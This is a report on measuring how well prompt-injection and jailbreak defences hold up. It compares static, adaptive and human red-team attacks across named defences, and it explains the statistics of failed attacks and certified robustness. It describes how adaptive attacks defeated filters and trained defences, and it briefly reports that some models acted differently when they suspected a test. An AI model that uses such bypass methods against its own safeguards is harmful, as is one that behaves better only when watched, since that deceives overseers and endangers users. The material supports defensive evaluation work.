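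- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes an attack, sees the target's response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. The team ran 32 such sessions per case and adjusted the attacking model's parameters to favour what had scored well.
- The search attack keeps a pool of candidates. One language model rewrites the promising ones, another grades the target's response from 1 to 10, and the program retains candidates that are both strong and varied. It could make up to 800 queries per case.
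- For the human attack, the team held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: an attacker may have the model's parameters, see only its output and the associated probabilities, or see only the output. They assumed ample computing power at every level because they wanted to test whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors gives no real security.

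| Defence | How it works | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted and tells the model to attend to it | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt that its developers optimised against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
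| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections, for use in agents | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter screens the text | Search | 90% or more for each |
| PIGuard | A separate filter screens the text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model that reads the text can still repeat a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
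| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | Search | 76%; 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Static attacks had succeeded far less often. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching in as few as 1% of cases, and the reported success rate of static attacks against MetaSecAlign was 2%.

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's request required. Repeating the user's request does not stop them, and a filter that looks for text overriding the user does not detect them. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing what the agent does in its second run. Once the search program had a description of MELON, it soon wrote injections that applied only during the first run.

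Nasr and colleagues warn that the figures in the table are not necessarily comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the benchmarks and goals differ. The results also depend on the underlying model. With Spotlighting, the search attack succeeded in 99% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 47% on GPT-5 Mini.

GPT-5 Mini also provides the clearest evidence against relying on a static test alone. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded on it, either with no defence or with any of the seven the team added, so the static scores gave no basis for choosing between defences. The search attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence.

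Some defences did help, however. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences like it added no robustness. With 80 test cases, that difference is too large to attribute to the choice of cases, but the search's results can vary a good deal from run to run. PIGuard cut attack success rates on all four models tested, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it also reduced utility from 74% to 39%, so the assistant failed at most of what its users asked for.

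Attack programs can also mislead the evaluator, because a program that optimises a score may raise it without achieving the attacker's goal. In the StruQ test, the program repeated a string many times, which made the target more likely to echo it but was not evidence about the defence. The team therefore checked every successful attack by hand. Such checks are most needed when a language model does the scoring, because that model can be manipulated too.

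### How much of the gap comes from adaptation

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences within one study. Their adaptive attacker is both defence-aware and iterative. For each defence they took the most successful attack of each kind. These are the results on Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

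| Defence | Highest static success rate | Highest adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| Average | 21.7% | 41.8% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. The averages hide large differences between defenses. Adaptation hardly changed the rate for Prompt Sandwiching but raised PIGuard's almost ninefold. PIGuard had the second-best static score of the seven defenses, but Prompt Sandwiching did far better against attackers who adapted.

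The gap does not measure the effect of adaptation alone, because the two columns use different cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on all of them, so they used 40 cases, chosen because a simple template had already succeeded against the undefended model. Some of the rise must come from this choice of easy targets. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the two effects. With only 40 cases, each one also shifts the adaptive success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

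Adaptive attacks are not always stronger than static ones. Against the undefended Qwen model, the six adaptive attacks succeeded in 32.1% of cases on average and the five static ones in 33.3%, even though the adaptive attacks had easier cases. The best adaptive attack, a version of Nasr's search, succeeded in 57.5% of its cases, although at least one template had already broken every one of them. An evaluator should therefore run both kinds and count a case as broken if either succeeds.

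The result of an adaptive attack can depend heavily on who carries it out. The highest attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 25% in this study and 96% in *The Attacker Moves Second*. This study allowed 200 queries per case and *The Attacker Moves Second* allowed 800, but that explains little of the gap, since half of the successful attacks on MetaSecAlign in the second study needed no more than 37 queries. The target models also differed, and the programs that wrote the attacks may not have been equally effective. A report that says only that a system "resisted adaptive attacks" therefore doesn't tell readers which of these results to expect.

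RETA, a defence that He and colleagues also propose, trains an agent to check each action against the user's request. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in more than 10% of cases. None of the seven older defences did as well, but RETA's result comes from its developers' own test with the smaller budget. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr's team broke had also looked good in their developers' tests.

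Attack programs also tend to produce similar attacks. When He et al. used a program to generate injections for training, its output concentrated on two templates. Training a model on these injections raised the success rate of one family of attacks not in the training data from 25.7% to 30.7%. A long list of successful attacks from such a program may therefore exploit only one or two flaws.

### Inviting people to break the system

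Algorithms that needed little compute found attacks on image classifiers far better than people could, but people were still better at finding attacks on language models in 2025. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for breaking agents in 40 challenges built on AgentDojo. Participants wrote the injected text and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. Both the participants and the search program attempted 29 scenarios. The search program succeeded in 69% of them within its 800 queries, while the participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

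This comparison favors the participants, because hundreds of them could try a scenario while the search ran once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search succeeded more often than the other two. So a company that hires one good tester should not expect that person to do as well as hundreds of participants combined.

In the same competition, the success rate per submission was a poor guide to whether anyone could break a system. With MELON, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5.8% to nearly zero, yet participants still defeated every challenge. With Spotlighting, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Spotlighting probably did not make the model that much weaker. The participants attacking the two versions may have differed in skill, or they may have reused text that had worked on one version to attack the other.

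*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a later, larger competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models over three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. In the 41 scenarios, agents used online tools, worked on program code or operated a computer through its screen. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants would not favour particular companies.

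A participant succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of the attack. Earlier benchmarks had ignored concealment, although users often see only the final answer. A program checked the agent's actions, and in most scenarios a language model then judged the answer.

Participants broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite these low rates, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rate per attempt was 17 times as high for Gemini as for Claude, but participants broke Gemini in less than three times as many scenarios. The number of successes grew roughly in step with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

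The low success rates per attempt reflect the scoring as well as the models' strength. An attempt that a participant looked at but never submitted counts as a failure. The concealment rule also excludes many attacks in which the model carried out the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the rule. If the requirement is that an agent must never send money to a stranger, the higher figure is the relevant one, since the money is gone whether or not the agent mentions it.

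Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what attackers could achieve in a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information. But the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes, so an expert with the same information could exceed the average. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may not match how customers use them.

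### Success by number of attempts

Developers now publish some of these results in system cards, documents that describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic covered prompt injection in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results of an indirect injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and in 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

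Attack success rates by number of attempts also show how far real attacks depart from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which assumes independent attempts. The table compares the formula's predictions with the rates that Schneier, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report from Anthropic's cards and Gray Swan's tests.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
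|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test with very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |

The measured rates are all lower than the predictions, so some cases are easy to attack while others withstand many attempts. For Opus 4.5, 37% of cases withstood 100 attempts. An evaluator with the results can check what the weak cases have in common, which may point to something a developer can fix. The table does not show a trend from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, because only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same benchmark.

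The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 reports separately on coding, computer use and browsing. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed, while the same kind of attack on a computer's graphical interface produced the 78.6% in the table. Extra safeguards lowered this to 57.1%. A company that let the model operate office computers would have badly underestimated the risk if it had relied on the coding result.

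Anthropic had professional testers attack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments. VentureBeat reported that their success rate was about 31% before safeguards. Two months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. How reliable this result is depends on how many attacks were tried and how strong they were.

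OpenAI instead tests its models with GPT-Red, an attacking model it trained by rewarding successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, and its indirect attacks 3.77% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in the benchmark that Anthropic used, where the attacker had 15 attempts. The two results are compatible because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. But a buyer who compared OpenAI's 3.77% with Anthropic's 2.0% would greatly underestimate the difference between the models.

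*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's next system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection has improved again. However, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured success rates of attacks against it will be too low.

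### When a static test is the better choice

Static tests remain useful, mainly because they require so few resources. Nasr's search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 cases, or 64,000 for one combination of model and defence. Replaying a stored attack on the same cases takes 80 runs. Developers can replay attacks after every change to a prompt, filter or model, but few could run the search or hold a competition each time.

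Repeating the same attacks also reveals changes in the system. If a stored attack that failed last month succeeds today, the evaluator knows the attack hasn't changed and can look for the cause in the latest update. Adaptive tests are harder to compare over time. VentureBeat reported no successful attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, and later reported that an adaptive attack program succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on Opus 4.8. The newer model may have been more vulnerable in coding tasks, or it may have faced a better attacker or a less restricted environment. Running a fixed set of attacks on both models would have helped to determine which explanation was right.

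For some threats, a static attacker is realistic. People who plant an injection on a web page for any AI system that reads it seldom learn what the system did. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web came from just 54 templates, so replaying those templates is a fair test of how an agent handles what it would meet there today. Nasr and colleagues also grant that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. This reasoning suits an internal system that outsiders cannot query. It is weaker for a product sold to the public, because an attacker can buy an account, revise the injection in private until it works, and then plant it.

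The result of a static test depends heavily on where its attacks come from. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all 13 models. Overall success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A collection drawn from weak models will therefore make a strong model look safe, so evaluators should gather attacks from the most robust models available.

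They should also run each stored attack several times, because a single failure does not show that an attack has stopped working. In the same experiment, many attacks failed when the team repeated them on the model they had already broken.

A collection of attacks loses its value once developers can train on it. Dziemian and colleagues compared eight earlier agent benchmarks and found that none receives regular updates. They plan to hold new competitions every quarter and keep most of the attacks private. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but none of which had worked on the closed models.

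## What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable under the conditions of the test, as long as somebody has checked that the attacker reached the goal. A failed attack is less conclusive, because the system may be sound or the attack may have been too weak to find a flaw that is there. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the best evidence an evaluation can give for a defence is that a determined attempt to break it failed.

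### How far one failure should lower the estimate

Call a system vulnerable if some attacker within the threat model could succeed against it. Let v be the probability, before the test, that the system is vulnerable, and let s be the probability that the attack succeeds if it is. A failure can come about in two ways. Either the system is vulnerable and the attack misses the flaw, which has probability (1 − s)v, or the system is sound, which has probability 1 − v. After a failure, the probability that the system is vulnerable is therefore

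(1 − s)v / [(1 − s)v + 1 − v].

| Strength of the attack, s | Left after a failure if v = 80% | Left after a failure if v = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76% | 26% |
| 0.69 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 0.4% |

When a weak attack fails, the estimated probability that the system is vulnerable hardly changes. If the attack succeeds on 20% of vulnerable systems (s = 0.2), an evaluator who began at 80% should still be at 76%. If a strong attack with s = 0.9 fails, the probability falls only to 29%. To get from 80% to below 5% with a single failure, the evaluator would need an attack that succeeds on nearly 99% of vulnerable systems.

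The value 0.69 is the success rate of Nasr and colleagues' search program in scenarios where human participants always succeeded. Each time the program failed in those scenarios, it therefore missed a real vulnerability. If the program were equally effective against another system, its failure there would lower the estimated probability that the system is vulnerable from 80% to 55%, so the system would still be more likely vulnerable than not.

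The 80% starting point is invented, but it is not unusually pessimistic for a new defence. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that researchers should presume a defence ineffective until they have good evidence that it works, just as mathematicians do not accept a theorem until they have a proof.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator scores every attempt correctly. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. By the paper's rough figures, scoring programs that look for telltale words catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If one attempt in 100 really succeeds, only about 3% of the successes that such a program reports are real. A failure recorded by such a program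 also lowers the estimate less. For a single attempt with s = 0.9, the estimate would fall from 80% to 48%, compared with 29% under perfect scoring.

### Why the strength of an attack is rarely known

To measure s directly, an evaluator would need to run the attack on many systems that are similar to the one under test and known to be vulnerable, and count how many it breaks. But people usually learn that a system is vulnerable because an attack has worked on it. Systems with undiscovered flaws are therefore missing from such a test, and the attack would probably do worst on them. As a result, an estimate of s from past results is likely to be too high.

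The strength of an attack also varies greatly between systems. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published jailbreaks on ten models under the same conditions. On OpenAI's GPT-5.1, six of the jailbreaks never succeeded, while another succeeded in 94% of cases. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, the average success rate was 9% and half of the jailbreaks never succeeded, so an evaluator who had picked one at random would have had an even chance of seeing no success. Yet one jailbreak succeeded in 82% of cases. It hid the request inside a puzzle that the model had to solve in several steps, so a model that reliably refuses direct requests can still be vulnerable to it.

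Running more attacks helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two attacks each have s = 0.69 and both fail. If their chances of success are independent, the estimate falls from 80% to 28%. If the second attack misses every flaw that the first one misses, the estimate falls only to 55%, the same as after the first attack alone. Most pairs of attacks lie between these extremes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two popular attacks on image classifiers that are almost identical except for a random first step. An evaluator who runs both does twice the work and learns little more than from running one.

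### What repeated failures rule out

Evaluators often report many failures in a row, and statistics offers a simple bound for that case. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

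because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, because a trial with poor methods will also find none. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a side effect nobody saw in the trials can look more common than it is when regulators use the rule to label its frequency.

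Even when the limit on p is low, an attacker who tries repeatedly can have a good chance of success. After 0 successes in 300 attempts, p could still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To limit that chance to 5%, the evaluator would need about 5,840 failures in a row. As a rule of thumb, meeting the 5% limit takes nearly 60 times as many attempts as the attacker will make.

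Some software wrongly reports no uncertainty when every attack fails. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws repeated samples from the results and measures how much the samples vary. If all the results are failures, every sample contains only failures, and the software reports a range from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of jailbreaks with up to 100 attempts per request, notes such a case in its own results and gives the exact upper limit, 3.6%.

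The same study casts doubt on the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of succeeding. Some harmful requests got through on almost every attempt, others got through rarely, and many never did within 100 attempts. The overall success rate was still rising when the attempts ran out. If an evaluator makes one attempt on each of 300 randomly chosen requests and all fail, the attack might still work every time on 1% of requests, and an attacker who finds one of those needs only one attempt. If the evaluator makes all 300 attempts on one request, the bound applies only to that request.

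The bound fails altogether once the attacker learns between attempts. A bicycle lock with three wheels of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations. A random guess opens it with probability 0.1%, so 300 random guesses would all fail about 74% of the time, and the resulting limit of 1% per guess would be correct. But if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief who feels for the clicks opens the lock within 30 tries, while 30 random guesses would have a 3% chance. The limit derived from the 300 failures applies only to random guessing, so it doesn't cover this thief.

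An iterative attacker can learn from failed attempts, because confidence scores, partial compliance or the wording of a refusal can reveal which change brought the attack closer to success. Random testing is also a poor way to find rare flaws. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion times, whereas a directed search may find the failure quickly.

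Evaluators can still use the bound for an iterative attack if they count each complete run as one trial. If a search program runs on 80 randomly chosen cases and never succeeds, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3.7% per run, however many queries each run makes. This limit applies to further runs of the same program on similar cases. A better program, or a person who reads the logs and changes the approach, may have a much higher success rate.

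### Trying the attack where it should succeed

Since evaluators seldom know s, they can at least check that it is not close to zero. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues was written for image classifiers, and it collects checks that would each have exposed a flaw in some published evaluation:

- Run the attack on a system that is known to be vulnerable, such as the same model without its defence, or a model that somebody has deliberately weakened. An attack that fails there cannot say much about the defended system.
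- Relax the limits on the attacker until the attack must succeed. If the attacker may change each pixel by half of its full range, they can turn any picture into plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. An attack that still fails has a fault of its own.
- Double the number of steps. If the success rate goes up, the original attack stopped too early.
- Compare the attack with one that has less information. An attacker who can use the model's internals should do at least as well as one who sees only its answers, or who tries random changes. If the better-informed attack does worse, something is blocking it.
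- If the defence relies on randomness, fix the random choices and try again. The attack should now succeed, and the evaluator can restore the randomness step by step to see how much it contributes.

An evaluator can run a similar check on an AI agent by putting the attacker's request into the user's own message. If the agent still does not carry out the request, its failure to obey the same request in a web page is weak evidence that it resists prompt injection. The agent may lack the necessary tool, or it may refuse that action no matter who asks.

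*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) applied the first check to language models. It began with two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which use a model's internals to search for words that make it produce a given output. Against Vicuna, an early chatbot trained to avoid toxic language, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%. The training might have made Vicuna robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to find inputs that would have worked.

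To find out which, they built cases in which they knew a successful input existed. They put many different word sequences in front of a short piece of text and recorded what GPT-2, an older and more easily attacked model, produced next. After "Barack", for example, the model nearly always continues with "Obama", but it may produce a closing bracket instead if the text before "Barack" contains an opening bracket. They chose such rare outputs, with a probability of about one in a million, as the attacker's goal, so at least one input within the permitted length would reach it.

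| Method | Cases solved within the permitted length | Cases solved with ten times the length |
|---|---|---|
| Trying inputs by brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The low success rates against Vicuna were therefore almost worthless as evidence of robustness. If s is ARCA's 11.1%, a failed attack lowers an 80% estimate that the model is vulnerable only to 78%. That rate was measured on GPT-2, and an attack that rarely succeeds on the easier model is unlikely to do well on the harder one, so a failure against Vicuna is even weaker evidence.

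The team conjectured that better attacks on text would succeed, partly because altered images had made several models that accept pictures produce toxic text in every case. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack that succeeded in 96% of cases against a model with an added defence.

### Planting a flaw in the defended system

Testing an attack on another system with a known vulnerability doesn't show that it would find a flaw in the defended system, because the defence itself may interfere with the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues solved this problem by planting a flaw in the defended classifier. They replaced only the network's last layer, which turns its internal measurements of an image into a verdict. For each test image, they trained a new last layer to give one verdict for slightly altered copies and another for copies with the largest permitted alteration. Every image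 then had at least one permitted alteration that changed the verdict, and the team ran the original developers' attack to see whether it would find one.

An attack passed the test if it found the planted flaw in at least 95% of images. The attacks that developers had used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed. For one defence, which nobody had yet broken, the attack found the flaw in only 4% of images. The researchers found in the code that part of the network kept adjusting itself during the attack. After they corrected this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the flaw every time. Against the real defence, the corrected attack cut the share of images classified correctly from 60.15% to 1% or less.

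In a second case, the defence included a detector for altered images, which the original attack did not account for. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector reduced the defence's reported accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Passing such a test does not prove that an attack is good enough, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the developer's attack tried to change whatever verdict the model gave, so it sometimes corrected the verdict on an image the model had misread. The test could not expose this error because the version of the model with the planted flaw always classified the unaltered image correctly. In the other, the planted flaw was so easy to find that random changes exposed it more than 75% of the time. The team therefore recommends comparing the attack with random guessing and making the planted flaw as hard to find as possible while ensuring that a good attack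 can still find it.

An attack that breaks the real system shows that the system is vulnerable, even if the attack failed the test. Four improved attacks missed the pass mark but still broke the real defences. The test matters when an attack on the real system has failed and someone wants to treat that failure as evidence that the system is secure.

### Blocked gradients and missing feedback

Evaluators can also check the attack itself for problems while it runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways gradient attacks go wrong and a measurable sign of each.

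| What goes wrong | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A component of the defence blocks the gradient | The gradient is zero, or the program cannot compute it | Replace that component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Randomness or noise makes the gradient useless | The model's error jumps after tiny changes to the input | Average over many slightly different inputs |
| The program returns its last attempt instead of its best | An earlier attempt had succeeded | Keep the best attempt |
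| The attack stops too early | The error was still moving in the attacker's favour during the last steps | Use more or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | It fools a simplified copy but not the full system | Aim the attack at the full system |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the alteration | Change the score that the attack tries to improve |

Pintor and colleagues found the third fault, an ordinary programming mistake, in versions of a standard attack in four widely used software libraries. Many people could therefore have recorded successful attacks as failures.

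The researchers then repeated the evaluations of seven defences, most of which others had already shown to be weaker than reported. Under the developers' own attacks, the models had classified between 32% and 95% of images correctly. After the researchers repaired the attacks, no model classified more than 9% correctly. One defence fell from 48% to 0% when they raised the number of attack steps from 10 to 100. Another model, which had adversarial training, still classified 48% correctly and showed none of the six signs, so the method does not flag every defence that withstands an attack.

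Six further defences did show the last sign. Against each one, standard attacks failed on at least two of the ten images tested, even with no limit on the alteration, and against one defence they failed on all ten. These failures made the published success rates unreliable, but they did not show how weak the defences were. The absence of all six signs does not show that a system is robust either. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of mistake but cannot guarantee that no others remain.

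Attacks on language models often work without gradients, but they can lack feedback in much the same way. If every attempt in a reinforcement learning attack earns a reward of zero, the attacking model cannot tell which attempts came close to working. *PISmith* (2026) shows that the failure may be due to the attack rather than the defence. Against a version of MetaSecAlign, an attacking model trained with a standard method kept earning almost no reward and soon stopped trying new kinds of text. A revised method, which kept the attempts varied and gave more weight to the rare successes, improved steadily against the same defence.

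In *RAISED* (October 2026), Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues ran into this problem with a new defence. They train a model to respond to a document containing an injection as the original model would have responded to the same document without the injection. This reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks against Google's Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried an adaptive attack with PISmith, using its published code and settings, but the reward stayed at exactly zero for most combinations of model and defence.

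A recent adaptive attack had a success rate of zero against RAISED, but the RAISED paper leaves those runs out of its results and limits its claims to static attacks, explaining that a failed optimisation run is no evidence of robustness. This caution was justified, because SecAlign++, the training method behind MetaSecAlign, did about as well as RAISED on the same static test, with an attack success rate of 1.1%, and an adaptive search had already broken MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases.

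The decision leaves the strength of RAISED against adaptive attackers unknown. Running PISmith on the undefended Gemma model as a control could have narrowed the question, because stored attacks already succeed on that model 39.5% of the time. If PISmith earned no reward there either, the problem would clearly be the attack or its settings. If it succeeded there but failed against RAISED, that would be some evidence that RAISED resists adaptive attackers, though it would still be unclear how strong that evidence was.

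Their static tests deal with two other kinds of misleading failure. They make sure the agent has the tool the attacker wants it to use, so no attack fails merely because the action is impossible. They also record utility under attack. With the filter PromptGuard 2, the attack success rate on Gemma fell from 39.5% to 16.1%, but utility fell from 64.0% to 42.9%. Some of those attacks may have failed because the agent stopped working before it reached the harmful action.

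### The cost of breaking a system

A failed attack still shows what did not work at a certain price, and that price often matters because most attackers want a profit. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes independent attempts pays c/p on average for each success. At 50 cents an attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $50. A thief who hopes to steal a $20 gift card would lose money, but one who can empty a bank account would not be deterred. A defence that raises the cost per success from $1 to $50 therefore stops some real attackers, even though every evaluator would call the system vulnerable.

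Nasr and colleagues disregarded how much computation their attacks needed and left the search for more efficient ones to later research. They accept that a system can be secure because an attack would take too much computation, since no one has enough computing power to break a good cipher. A few days of computing time is a much smaller obstacle, but it may be enough to protect something of little value to an attacker.

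Estimates of the resources an attack needs have the same weakness as failed attacks, because they reflect only the attacks the evaluator found, and somebody else may find one that needs less. The defence that fell from 48% to 0% with 100 steps had looked good only because its developers stopped at 10, and the additional steps took very little compute. Carlini and colleagues remark that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They also suggest a measure that does not depend on the budget. When the attacker may alter an image as much as they like, the success rate will always be 100%, so evaluators should report how large an alteration the attack needed.

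A high development cost can also be misleading if the attack can be reused. An injection that takes $5,000 to develop costs 50 cents per target if the attacker can send it unchanged to 10,000 people. Cost therefore gives the most protection where an attacker has to develop a new attack for each victim, and much less where thousands of customers use the same model with the same defence.

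## Evidence from proofs and from system design

Even if every known attack on a system fails, a better attack might succeed. Two kinds of evidence can cover attacks that nobody has tried. One is a mathematical proof that no attack of a certain kind can change a model's output. The other is a system design that removes something an attack needs, such as a route by which untrusted text reaches the model that chooses an agent's actions.

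### Randomised smoothing

For a small neural network, a program can check whether any permitted alteration of an input would change the verdict. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no such exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, which is too few for classifying ordinary photographs. They improved an alternative, randomised smoothing, which needs only the network's answers and so works at any size. On the image site, the filter would work like this:

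1. Make many copies of an uploaded image and add random noise to each. The noise in every colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy with the ordinary network.
3. Return the class that the network gives most often. The noise and the majority vote together form a new, smoothed classifier.
4. Estimate pA, the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning class, and pB, the same probability for the runner-up.
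5. Calculate the radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies.

The smoothed classifier assigns the same class to every altered image whose Euclidean distance from the original is less than R. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, where each value is on a scale from 0 to 1.

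If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Within that distance, an attacker could change 1,000 colour values by about 9 levels each out of 255, or every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by less than one level.

The proof works because an alteration δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the network must treat the shared part alike. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would suffer most from the move. For that network, the probability of the original class falls from pA to

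Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the alteration. In the example, an alteration of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to 91% at worst. Only at 1.16 can it reach 50%, where the majority may flip. The argument assumes nothing about the network, and it holds however much the attacker knows.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a real network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on pA, then set pB to 1 − pA. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the lower limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The number of copies also caps the radius, for the same statistical reason that a run of failed attacks never brings the upper limit on p to zero. Even if all 100,000 copies are classified the same way, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 1.9 at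 σ = 0.5.

### What the radius leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the verdict stays the same, but the verdict can still be wrong. If the filter classifies a violent image as harmless, the procedure may certify that classification.

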